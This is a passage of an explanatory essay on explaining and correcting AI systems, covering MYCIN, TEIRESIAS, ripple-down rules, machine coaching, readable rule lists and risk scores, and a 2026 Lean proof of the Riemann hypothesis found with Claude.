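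He was harsher about the idea of transferring knowledge from experts to a program and then to students. He wrote that it made knowledge engineers like priests who received the word from above and passed it down as commandments. The idea also left out what users already knew and how physicians decide when a tidy classification of diseases is misleading. Given another chance, he would have handed MYCIN to the students and challenged them to find real cases where it failed and explain why.

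Clancey also came to think that a program's transparency depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people using it. If he was right, nobody can tell from a system's rules alone whether people can follow its reasoning, because the same trace may be clear to a specialist and useless to a student. Making more knowledge explicit can also make it harder to apply. If a metarule such as "ask general questions" becomes a list of the exact circumstances in which to do so, the program needs more information before it can act and may miss situations where the advice would have helped.

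### Seventeen million lines

A trace can also contain everything a reader needs and still be too long to follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it comprised 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

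The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. According to their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the result. At the end, they say they look forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected the first reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that distilling its ideas would take years. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* thought mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The mathematician Terence Tao placed it at the far end of a range from proofs people can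 read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) responds to the concern that a large batch of AI-made proofs from OpenAI also offered no insight. Letovsky's doctoral research in the 1980s examined how programmers come to understand code, partly from transcripts of them thinking aloud while they maintained it. Because Lean can be seen as a programming language, Letovsky hopes that some of what researchers learned about code will apply to mathematics.

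On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check. At one line a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need about 97 years to read the original and about five months to read the new one. But the team also released an edition meant for human readers, which has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the shortest version.

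Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It is unfinished, and it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright.

### Ways to shorten an explanation

The most obvious remedy is to remove steps that the reader does not need. The old digitalis program reported that it had added a condition to its "reasons of reduction", a record-keeping step that could only puzzle a physician. XPLAIN labels such steps so its explanations can omit them. NEOMYCIN mentions a task only when the task shifts attention, for instance from a list of possible diseases to one of them.

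*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes a volunteer project that tried to shorten the Riemann proof by deleting all the code the final theorem did not use. This would have removed about 8% at most, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, but it depends on most of the rest, which builds its mathematical tools. Sernau's team achieved the large reduction by rewriting the proof.

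Grouping replaces many steps with one larger idea. MYCIN's rule for protein in the spinal fluid is a table of five ranges, each with its own certainty factors for up to four types of meningitis. An expert summed it up for Clancey by saying that low protein suggests a viral infection and high protein suggests a bacterial, fungal or tubercular one. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) uses grouping on a much larger scale, sorting the proof into fourteen components and describing it as one hard estimate about sums over primes, followed by two well-understood transformations. A mathematician can grasp that plan quickly, but nearly all the difficulty lies in the hard estimate.

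An explanation can also leave out what the listener already knows. In a sample dialogue with XPLAIN, the user first asks why the program needs the potassium level and gets the whole causal argument. When the user then asks about calcium, the answer is that high calcium "also" has this effect and that the program will reduce the dose "as with decreased serum-k" (potassium). The program has to keep a record of its earlier explanations to do this.

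Finally, a system can answer the question the person has in mind, which is often "Why this and not that?" *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people prefer simple, contrastive explanations to exhaustive traces. Suppose a reader asks why the library will renew the novel but not the atlas. Both books have reservations, so that fact doesn't explain the difference. The answer is that Ben's reservation for the novel is more than a month away, and there is no evidence that Carla's for the atlas is. If the reader instead asks why the library refuses to renew the atlas today when it renewed it last week, the answer may be that Carla has reserved it since. The proof tree for the refusal is the same in both cases and doesn't show which comparison the reader wants.

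### An experiment on irrelevant detail

Saribatur and colleagues tested two of these remedies on explanations from answer set programs. In one example, a flower is scented if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud. If every flower being considered has spiky leaves, that condition does not help to tell them apart, so *removal* deletes it. Water and mud lead to the same conclusion, so *clustering* merges them into "water or mud".

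The researchers recruited participants online and gave each three classification tasks, on flowers, mushrooms and cacti. In each task, participants saw two specimens from the target class, such as slow-growing cacti, with an explanation of why they belonged to it. Without further explanations, they then classified six new specimens, three of which belonged to the class, and rated their confidence. Each person was randomly assigned one type of explanation for the whole study. The paper gives a final sample of 99, although its four groups add up to 97.

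| Explanation | People | Accuracy, compared with full explanation | Answer time, compared with full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | – | – |
| Clustering | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Shorter (p = 0.018) |

Clustering therefore improved understanding, measured by accuracy on new specimens, although the overall effect of explanation type on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049). People who got both clustering and removal answered faster than people who got clustering alone (p = 0.017), but removal by itself made no significant difference to answer time, perhaps because that group was so small. Saribatur and colleagues use answer time to measure mental effort and conclude that removal reduces it, which is a broader claim than these results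 support.

The participants did not notice the benefit. Shorter explanations did not make them significantly more confident, and all four groups found the explanations about equally useful. A designer who relied on users' ratings would have seen no reason to simplify the explanations.

The experiment did not test whether people could find a mistake in the reasoning, and removing details could make that harder. The researchers decided which details were irrelevant by looking at all eight specimens in each task, including the six in the test. A simplified explanation therefore could not mislead anyone about those eight, but it could mislead them about others. For example, someone who learned the shortened flower rule would expect a smooth-leaved flower to be scented if it met the other two conditions. The program would not draw that conclusion, but the explanation would not show that leaves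 mattered.

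## How does such a system take advice?

Correcting a faulty step found in one of MYCIN's traces normally took two people, a physician who knew what was wrong and a programmer who could write the correction in LISP. Randall Davis, who built MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, designed TEIRESIAS to do the programmer's part. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session from December 1975 in which an expert rejects one of MYCIN's conclusions and teaches it a new rule.

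### Finding the missing rule

MYCIN has just named two organisms that might be causing a blood infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus*, should. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the fault. It begins with the organism that should not have appeared and works backwards through the record of the consultation:

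1. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which produced *Pseudomonas*. The rule applies to a gram-negative, facultative rod whose category MYCIN has not been able to establish.
2. The expert answers that the rule is correct but should have failed here, because MYCIN ought to have known the category. It was Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS lists two rules that could have reached this category, Rule 116 and Rule 050, and marks the condition that stopped each one. Rule 050, for instance, requires the patient to have caught the infection in hospital.
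4. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied. The remaining possibility is a missing rule, and TEIRESIAS asks for one that would put this organism in the Enterobacteriaceae.

Rule 037, which MYCIN used in the dialogue about WHY, also seems to fit this patient, whose infection began outside hospital. The printed session doesn't show why the rule is missing from the list.

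Davis thought this way of asking was the method's main advantage. A question such as "What should I know about the patient?" is almost impossible to answer well. It is much easier to look at one mistake, with the facts and rules that led to it, and say what knowledge the program lacked. This matters most in fields where experts have never put much of their knowledge into words, such as that of Clancey's physicians, who struggled to justify rules they followed every day.

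### Misreading the expert

The expert types a rule with two conditions, in English. TEIRESIAS names it Rule 383 and prints its own version for approval, which has four:

| What the expert typed | How TEIRESIAS first read it | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's infection is primary bacteremia | Therapy should also cover primary bacteremia, *and* the patient caught the infection in hospital | The infection is primary bacteremia |
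| The site is one of the sterile sites | The culture came from a sterile source, *and* the organism is not normally found at this site | The site of the culture is one of those that are normally sterile |

The program makes these mistakes because it does not analyse grammar. It looks up everything in MYCIN's vocabulary that each word might refer to, then uses the results to fill the blanks in the templates for MYCIN's basic functions. The word "infection" occurs in the descriptions of several facts, so it leads to several candidate conditions. TEIRESIAS scores each candidate on how well it fits both the words and a *rule model*, a statistical summary of the existing rules on the same subject. The rule model counts for more, and Davis admits that the program therefore tends to "hear what it expects to hear".

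The corrections take a few keystrokes. When the expert rejects the first condition, TEIRESIAS offers its next-best reading, which is right. It also proposes deleting the condition about hospital, because that condition relies on a different sense of "infection" from the new reading and the program allows each word only one sense. The expert then deletes the wrong condition from the second line, undoes the deletion and removes the right one. Finally, TEIRESIAS translates the LISP code back into English, so the expert approves the rule that MYCIN will run, which may differ from the rule the expert typed.

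TEIRESIAS next compares the new rule with its rule model and displays a message that begins "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis." The message states that most rules about an organism's category that mention the site and the infection also mention where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add this, and the program fills in the gastrointestinal tract from the patient's record. This guess ensures that the rule applies to this patient, though it could be too narrow for others. The rule model summarises only six rules, so some of its patterns may be coincidences. Davis suggested that a better version would let the expert judge each pattern when the program found it.

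Before it stores the rule, TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for the reason behind it, and records the answer with the expert's name, the date and the case. MYCIN's experts had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make little sense, and Davis wanted to spare later experts that confusion. The program then runs the consultation again. Its results no longer include *Pseudomonas*, and now include *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule corrects all three errors because it supplies the category that a second, existing rule needed before it could apply.

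Davis had made the example easier than a real case by deliberately deleting one working rule, so one rule was enough to fix the fault. The log lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of Rule 383, which suggests that the program's designer played the expert. Davis recommended the method for the later stages of building a knowledge base, when only one or two rules may be missing. At an early stage, whole areas of the subject are missing, and it is more useful to work on groups of rules.

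### What the expert has to understand

TEIRESIAS works only if the expert has a rough idea of how MYCIN applies its rules. An expert can't judge whether Rule 184 "should have failed" without knowing that a rule fails when one of its conditions does. Davis called this a nontrivial assumption but thought a short briefing would be enough. The briefing would present one sample rule, explain its parts, and outline backward chaining and how MYCIN collects all the evidence it can.

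He also assumed that the inference engine was sound and that only the knowledge needed work. An expert who accepts every rule but still rejects the conclusion can tell TEIRESIAS so, but the program offers this choice only as a last resort, and the expert cannot repair the engine by adding rules. Heckerman's burglar alarm example illustrates such a fault in how certainty factors combine.

The most serious gap is that TEIRESIAS looked for a new rule's side effects by rerunning only one consultation, which left its effects on other patients unchecked. Davis left open how a new rule affects the rest of the knowledge base. Part of the difficulty was that inconsistency has no obvious definition for rules with certainty factors. Two rules that are identical except for their strengths clearly conflict, but most cases are less clear.

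### Exceptions guarded by old cases

Researchers in Sydney ran into the same problem over years of maintaining Garvan-ES1, an expert system that added comments to thyroid test results. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), they noticed that experts justify a conclusion to fit the case in front of them and never explain how they reached it. The researchers took this as a fact about expertise, not a failing of the experts, and looked for a way to keep each piece of advice within the context that prompted it.

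In a method called ripple-down rules, an expert reviews the system's conclusions during ordinary work and does nothing when they are right. When one is wrong, the expert adds an exception to the rule that produced it, and the system stores the case with the new rule. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule.

Richards explains the procedure with animals. Suppose that the system starts out knowing nothing and meets five of them:

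1. The first animal croaks and reproduces in water. The expert says that it is a frog and gives croaking as the reason.
2. The next one growls and has black spots. The frog rule does not apply, so the expert adds a rule that an animal with black spots is a leopard. The system will try it only on animals that do not croak.
3. The third animal croaks, reproduces in water, and has black spots and short back legs. The system calls it a frog, but it is a toad. The expert has to choose a feature that the toad has and the stored frog lacks. Reproducing in water will not do, because the frog does that too, so the expert chooses the short back legs.
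4. A growling animal with stripes matches nothing, and the expert adds a rule for tigers.
5. The last animal has black spots on a black coat. The system calls it a leopard, and the expert adds an exception for panthers.

The knowledge base now looks like this:

- If it croaks, it is a frog
  - except that if its back legs are short, it is a toad
- Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard
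  - except that if it is black, it is a panther
- Otherwise, if it has stripes, it is a tiger

To classify an animal, the system starts at the top and follows the path whose conditions hold. The last rule that applies gives the answer. Unlike TEIRESIAS, the system required the expert to choose a feature that the stored frog lacks, so the toad exception cannot change what the system concludes about that frog.

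The justification for a conclusion includes every condition on the path. The full justification for calling an animal a panther is that it does not croak, has black spots and is black. The croaking condition is there only because a frog happened to come first. It could easily puzzle a reader, like the age condition in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism.

A later version of the method can reach several conclusions about one case. *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Preston, Compton and colleagues, demonstrates this with a toy program that gives advice about the weather. On a hot, rainy day with little wind, the program recommends a raincoat. A user who would rather have shorts and an umbrella adds one rule for each, plus a *stopping rule* that cancels the raincoat when it is hot. The system tries all its top-level rules on every case, so a new rule might wrongly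 apply to many old cases. The program shows the user a stored case that the new rule would wrongly cover, and the user adds a condition to exclude it. They repeat this until no such case is left, usually after two or three rounds.

Exceptions also help with vague terms. A laboratory might count a reading of TSH, a hormone that controls the thyroid, as high when it is above 6. A pathologist may feel that 6.5 means little when the patient's other results are borderline too. With ripple-down rules, the pathologist can keep the definition and add an exception for readings between 6 and 8 in such patients. Preston and colleagues think this matches how experts talk, since experts would rather redefine a term for the case at hand than work out a definition that covers every case.

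### Two thousand rules in a hospital

Ripple-down rules had their first large test in PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that the system went into use with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. A registrar in chemical pathology, a doctor in specialist training, wrote the rules. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it.

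Members of the team founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to laboratories. Its customers' pathologists build their own knowledge bases after a few days of training, and the largest has about 16,000 rules. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. One knowledge base reached 3,000 rules over eight years, and its builders spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. That makes at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule, which is consistent with the median. Richards gives a similar time and adds that it does not rise as the knowledge base grows.

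These numbers are good evidence that people who know little about how a program works can correct it, and keep doing so for years. However, the numbers come largely from the company and its founders, and Paul Compton, one of the method's inventors, owns a small share of the company. The two minutes also exclude most of the thinking, because by the time pathologists decide to add a rule, they have already read the report, disagreed with the comment and noticed why. Someone also has to design the list of features they choose from, and connecting the software to a laboratory's computers is a major job.

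### Coaching a phone assistant

An ordinary user has neither a list of features nor a few days for training. *Machine Coaching* (2019), by Loizos Michael, a computer scientist at the Open University of Cyprus, proposed a way for such a user to correct a personal assistant by arguing with it. Michael meant it partly as a way to realise McCarthy's advice taker.

The example is an assistant that handles phone calls. It starts with six rules:

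- r1: if the day is from Monday to Friday, it is not a day off
- r2: if the time is from 9 am to 5 pm and it is not a day off, the user is at work
- r3: if the time is from midnight to 6 am, the assistant may not interrupt
- r4: if the user is at work and in a meeting, the assistant may not interrupt
- r5: if the user is at work, set the ringing to a low volume
- r6: if the assistant may not interrupt and a call comes in, disable ringing

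At 11:30 on a Tuesday, the user's spouse calls during a meeting and the phone stays silent. The user later asks why. The assistant replies that it was Tuesday, that the call came at 11:30 and that the user was in a meeting, and it cites r1, r2 and r4. The user answers, "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" The assistant looks up the spouse's number, S, and adds a rule:

- r7: if a call comes in from number S, the assistant may interrupt

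It also gives r7 priority over r3 and r4, the two rules whose conclusion r7 contradicts.

To work out what follows from rules that disagree, Michael uses a theory of argumentation that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It needs four definitions:

- An *argument* is a smallest set of facts and rules that leads to a conclusion. If you could remove a rule and still reach the conclusion, the set was too big.
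- A *priority* ranks one rule above another. It can hold only between rules with opposite conclusions.
- One argument *attacks* another if it ends in the opposite of something the other concludes, either at the end or along the way. The attack fails if the rule under attack has priority over the attacker's last rule. A plain fact also defeats any rule that contradicts it.
- The *grounded model* is the set of arguments left standing. To find it, accept every argument that nothing attacks, and reject every argument that an accepted one attacks. Then ignore the rejected arguments and accept any others that no longer have an attacker. Repeat until nothing changes.

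Applied to the call on Tuesday, and leaving out the short argument that it was not a day off, this gives:

| Rules in the argument | Conclusion | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r2 | The user is at work | Accepted | Accepted |
| r1, r2, r5 | Ring at a low volume | Accepted | Accepted |
| r1, r2, r4 | The assistant may not interrupt | Accepted | Rejected |
| r1, r2, r4, r6 | Disable ringing | Accepted | Rejected |
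| r7 | The assistant may interrupt | – | Accepted |

Before the advice, no argument attacks any other, so the assistant accepts them all and disables the ringing. Afterwards, r7 attacks both arguments that rely on r4. They cannot attack back, because r7 has priority. The assistant accepts r7, rejects the two arguments and lets the phone ring quietly. If a colleague calls during the same meeting, r7 does not apply and the phone stays silent.

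Without the priority, r7 and the argument from the meeting would attack each other, and the grounded model would contain neither. The phone would still ring, because the argument for disabling it would have an undefeated attacker. But the assistant could not explain the ringing by saying that interrupting was allowed, because it would not have concluded whether it was.

A knowledge base with *t* rules can produce on the order of $2^t$ arguments, far too many to list. Michael shows that the assistant only needs to record which rules survive, and that it can find them in time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base and the case.

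### Four objections and a guarantee

Michael imagines that the coach also has a private knowledge base and compares the assistant's explanation with it. The coach can raise four kinds of objection:

- *Unrecognised.* The explanation uses a rule that the coach does not hold. An assistant might have picked up r1 from web pages, for instance, and a user in a country where people work on Sundays might not accept it.
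- *Superfluous.* The explanation includes a rule that does no work. The night-time rule, r3, has no place in an explanation of a call at 11:30 in the morning.
- *Incomplete.* The explanation lacks a rule that the coach would have used. In another of Michael's examples, the phone rings loudly on a Saturday during a work trip abroad, because the assistant could not conclude that the user was at work. The user tells it, "If I am abroad on a work trip, then I am at work."
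- *Indefensible.* The coach has a counterargument and knows of nothing that would defeat it.

The spouse's call fits the last two descriptions equally well, because r7 was missing from the assistant's explanation and is also a counterargument that the assistant could not answer. In both cases, the assistant adds the coach's rule and ranks it above any existing rule that conflicts with it. It deletes rules that the coach does not recognise or finds superfluous.

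Michael then asks whether such a conversation ever ends. If cases arrive at random from a fixed distribution, Theorem 4.3 of the paper guarantees that, for any small ε and δ, the assistant will, with probability at least 1 − δ, reach a knowledge base to which the coach objects in at most a fraction ε of later cases. This takes time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of a case and the size of the coach's knowledge base. The assistant can learn from whatever calls come in, without choosing instructive ones.

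In the proof, the assistant starts with no rules, corrects itself after each objection and stops after a long enough run of cases without one. For example, if the coach would still object to more than 5% of cases, the chance of 59 in a row passing without objection is below $0.95^{59}$, which is less than 5%. The full proof needs a longer run because each correction gives the assistant another chance to pass by luck.

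The guarantee depends on the coach's rules fitting into a single ranking. A person might let calls from a spouse interrupt meetings, meetings block calls about deliveries, calls about deliveries interrupt naps, and naps block calls from the spouse. Each preference sounds reasonable, but together they form a circle, so no single ranking can satisfy them all. Because the assistant always ranks the newest rule above the rules it conflicts with, it could go on reordering these four forever.

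The theorem limits the computer's work but does not account for the patience required of the coach, who has to read a full explanation of every case, including the 59 or more at the end that need no correction. The coach must also apply the same private rules every time, but the Sydney researchers had built their method on the observation that experts' reasons change with the case.

### Do people argue this way?

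The 2019 paper hypothesized that people would find this kind of advice natural to give. It suggested testing this with questionnaires, reaction times, eye movements or pupil size, but reported no such test. A later article by Michael called coaching "cognitively light" and supported this with general findings from psychology, such as evidence that people reason by argument and find counterarguments easy to produce.

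Experiments on how people argue give some reason for caution. Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus tested whether formal argumentation could predict which arguments people would use in a discussion. In one experiment, which *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) summarises, 144 people held 72 discussions, choosing only from 40 prepared arguments, and the theory predicted their choices no better than chance. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that a machine-learning model trained on such discussions did much better, predicting a person's top three choices with 76% accuracy. When an assistant combined these predictions with a measure of relevance, people liked its suggestions more, and used them more often, than those the theory recommended.

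People may still be able to follow and correct kinds of argument they would not have chosen, which is all coaching requires. But the results weaken the case for treating argumentation as a model of how users think. They also suggest that an assistant could be formally right about which arguments survive and still give the user a reason that seems irrelevant.

Other work on exchanging explanations leaves the question open. In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023), a machine and a human take turns offering arguments about a disputed conclusion. In tests with a simulated human, some ways of choosing the machine's arguments settled significantly more disputes than others. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) recruited 97 people and let one group challenge a robot's explanations, but they picked their challenges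 from a set of four instead of writing corrections in their own words.

### Correcting a model with labels

The usual alternative to advice is to give a learning system more examples with the right answers. Michael describes how this might work with the phone. If the user keeps answering silenced calls from number S, the assistant may eventually learn an exception for that number. But if the spouse called mostly at night, during an overseas trip, and nobody else called at those hours, dropping the rule against night-time calls would fit the evidence just as well, and anyone could then wake the user. The user's advice about the spouse prevents this mistake from the first day.

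Michael argues this from an invented case and has not measured it, but the arithmetic of the library's scoring formula supports the point. Suppose the librarian marks the refusal of Anna's novel, which scored 2.7 against a limit of 2, as a mistake, and the programmer lowers the weight of a reservation from 1.9 to 1.1 to fit the new answer. The novel now scores 1.9, so Anna can renew it. But if the atlas that Carla wants today has also been out for 20 days with one earlier renewal, it scores 1.9 too, so it can be renewed and Carla can't have it. The formula has no input for when a reservation starts, so no choice of weights can separate the two books.

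Advice is similarly limited to the concepts a system already represents. The librarian could correct the symbolic program in one line only because the program already had a term for a distant reservation. TEIRESIAS builds new rules from MYCIN's existing vocabulary, the pathologists choose from features that a programmer has defined, and the phone assistant needs a record of which number belongs to the user's spouse. If a term is missing, somebody has to do more programming to add it and connect it to the data. Large language models change this part of the comparison most because they accept corrections in ordinary English.

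Some methods combine labels with reasons. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes one in which a teacher shows the system a small black bean and says that it is black because it is small. The reason identifies the relevant feature, and the survey reports large gains in performance in several fields. The teacher gives all these reasons in advance, whereas in coaching the user sees and responds to what the system has learned so far.

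The closest thing to a direct comparison is an IBM study on cleaning up Indian street addresses, which tested ripple-down rules against a commercial tool and two methods that learn from labelled examples. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that all of them did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the examples, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India. Its explanation is that the people who wrote the rules knew what an address should look like, while the other methods had learned patterns specific to one region. This is a single study, retold by supporters of the winning method, but it shows that a model can fit all the labelled corrections it has received and still learn the wrong pattern from them.

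### When the advice is wrong

TEIRESIAS can catch badly formed advice. It tests whether a new rule contradicts itself and whether it would fix the current error, but it cannot test whether the rule is true, and the expert can overrule its objections. What it treats as unusual depends on the rules it already has. Davis warned that if those rules are wrong, the program may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

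Ripple-down rules give better protection against advice that is too broad, but only when a stored case exposes the problem. Suppose the expert had distinguished the toad by its black spots instead of its short legs. The stored frog has no spots, so the system would have accepted the exception and would then have called every spotted frog a toad. Someone would have to notice this and add an exception to the exception. Richards reports that such chains of repairs are usually only two or three deep.

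In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton tested what happens when an expert gives poor reasons for correct verdicts. They used programs in place of human experts to build knowledge bases for a chess ending, thyroid tests and noughts and crosses. The simulated experts all knew the correct verdicts but chose the features to justify them differently. Some used all the relevant features, some used just one, and one picked features at random. The knowledge bases built with relevant features made about as many errors on new cases as rules that a standard learning program had derived from all the earlier examples. Those built on random reasons did worse. Irrelevant reasons therefore did harm even when the verdicts were correct, though incomplete reasons did surprisingly little harm. The simulated experts were not designed to give wrong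 verdicts, as a tired or mistaken person might.

A system can also warn people when its advice may not cover a case. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues had the program record the range of values from earlier cases for each path through the rules, and raise an alarm when a new case fell outside that range. In an early trial, they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, and the alarm caught every error but also gave needless warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, it caught many errors but not all. The program checked each value separately, so it could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

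The phone assistant is the easiest of these systems to mislead because it has no store of old cases and ranks the newest advice highest. The user who wanted to hear from a spouse during a meeting said nothing about the night, but r7 also overrides r3, so the spouse's next call at 3 am will ring. The user can then object again, and the assistant will add a narrower rule that outranks r7. Coaching is supposed to work this way, and the theorem guarantees that objections will become rare, but this only means that the assistant's decisions will match the coach's, whether or not the coach is right. Michael recommends the method only for everyday tasks that depend on personal preference and where a mistaken action would not have serious consequences.

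## Can a machine learn readable rules without losing accuracy?

To give advice, an expert has to notice a mistake and be able to say what is wrong. A program can also learn rules from records of past cases, without anyone writing them. To keep those rules readable, its designer has to restrict the program to models that a person can inspect as a whole. This may exclude more accurate models, and how much accuracy is lost depends mainly on the kind of data.

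### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming is a family of methods that learn logical rules from examples and background knowledge. The background knowledge, *B*, consists of facts and rules that the learner already has. Positive examples are statements that ought to follow, and negative examples are statements that ought not to. The learner looks for a set of rules, *H*, that together with *B* entails every positive example and none of the negative ones, where "entails" means "has as a logical consequence":

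$$B \cup H \models e^{+} \text{ for every positive example, and } B \cup H \not\models e^{-} \text{ for every negative one.}$$

Suppose the library has lost its renewal rules but kept its records. Carla has reserved the atlas, Dev has reserved a guidebook and Ben has reserved the novel, but only Ben's reservation is distant. Nobody has reserved the cookbook. The librarians refused to renew the atlas and the guidebook, which are the positive examples of "refuse", and they renewed the novel and the cookbook, which are the negative ones. Many learners start with the broadest possible rule and narrow it:

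1. "Refuse every book" covers both positive examples, but also both negative ones.
2. "Refuse a book if someone has reserved it" no longer covers the cookbook, but still covers the novel.
3. "Refuse a book if someone has reserved it and there is no evidence that the reservation is distant" covers only the atlas and the guidebook.

If the third rule had missed some of the refusals, the learner would have set aside the ones that rule covered and searched for another rule to cover the rest.

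The learned rule makes the same decisions as the librarians' original program, but it lacks the idea of a book being "in demand", which the human author used to organise the rules. Some learning programs can invent an intermediate concept like this, though a person has to give it a meaningful name.

The rules "refuse the atlas" and "refuse the guidebook" also satisfy the definition but are useless for any other book, so learners favour short, general rules. One clerical error can mean that no sensible set of rules fits every record, so most practical systems tolerate a few misclassified examples. Learning, like advice, is also limited to the concepts the system already has.

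### Rule lists

Most records come as a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, and simpler kinds of rule are enough. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program tries in order, and the first one that applies decides the case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a list that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

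1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply or dispute this list in seconds. For example, the first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no earlier offences.

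Older programs built their rules one condition at a time, keeping whichever condition helped most at each step. They might end up with 200 conditions where five would have done as well. CORELS looks for the list that minimises this total over all the training cases:

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If it is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. Suppose the best list of three rules misclassifies 34% of cases and the best list of four misclassifies 33.5%. With the penalties added, the totals are 0.370 and 0.375, so CORELS chooses the shorter list. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups that cannot contain the best one. On the Florida data, it found the best list and proved that it was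 the best in under a minute.

### Points tables

A scoring system gives each feature a small whole number of points and converts the total into a risk. Courts and hospitals have used such tables for decades, and people designed most of them by hand. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe a program, RiskSLIM, that learns them from data. With doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, they built a table called 2HELPS2B that estimates whether a patient in intensive care will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. The data were 5,427 recordings of brain activity (EEGs) from 41 hospitals. There were 87 variables, of which the table uses six:

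| Finding | Points | Example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 | 0 |
| Epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 | 1 |
| Any of three named patterns that are one-sided or arise separately on both sides | 1 | 0 |
| Patterns with fast or sharp activity on top | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

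The logistic formula turns a total *s* into a probability between 0 and 1. The risks printed with the table correspond to this version of it:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-3)}}$$

For the example patient, *s* is 4, so the risk is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Without the earlier seizures, the total would be 3 and the risk 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

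Researchers often measure such models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has a seizure scores higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table's AUC was 0.819 on patients it had not learned from, and its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 2.7 percentage points on average. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* cites several later studies that validated the score in critically ill patients.

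The usual shortcut is to fit a formula with decimal weights and round them. Ustun and Rudin tried this on the records of released prisoners, using at most five features. Rounding gave an AUC of 0.555 for predicting rearrest, barely better than guessing. Scaling up the weights before rounding raised the AUC to 0.692, but the predicted risks were then wrong by 24 percentage points on average. RiskSLIM, which searches directly for good whole-number weights, reached 0.699 with an average error of 2.4 points. A readable model may therefore perform poorly because of how it was built rather than because it is readable.

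### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Many of these explanations are simple models that imitate the opaque model's outputs. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) calls the accuracy of this imitation *fidelity*.

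Rudin's central argument is that people could use a perfect imitation of an opaque model in place of the model itself. If they still need the opaque model, the imitation must be wrong about it in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading the explanation cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

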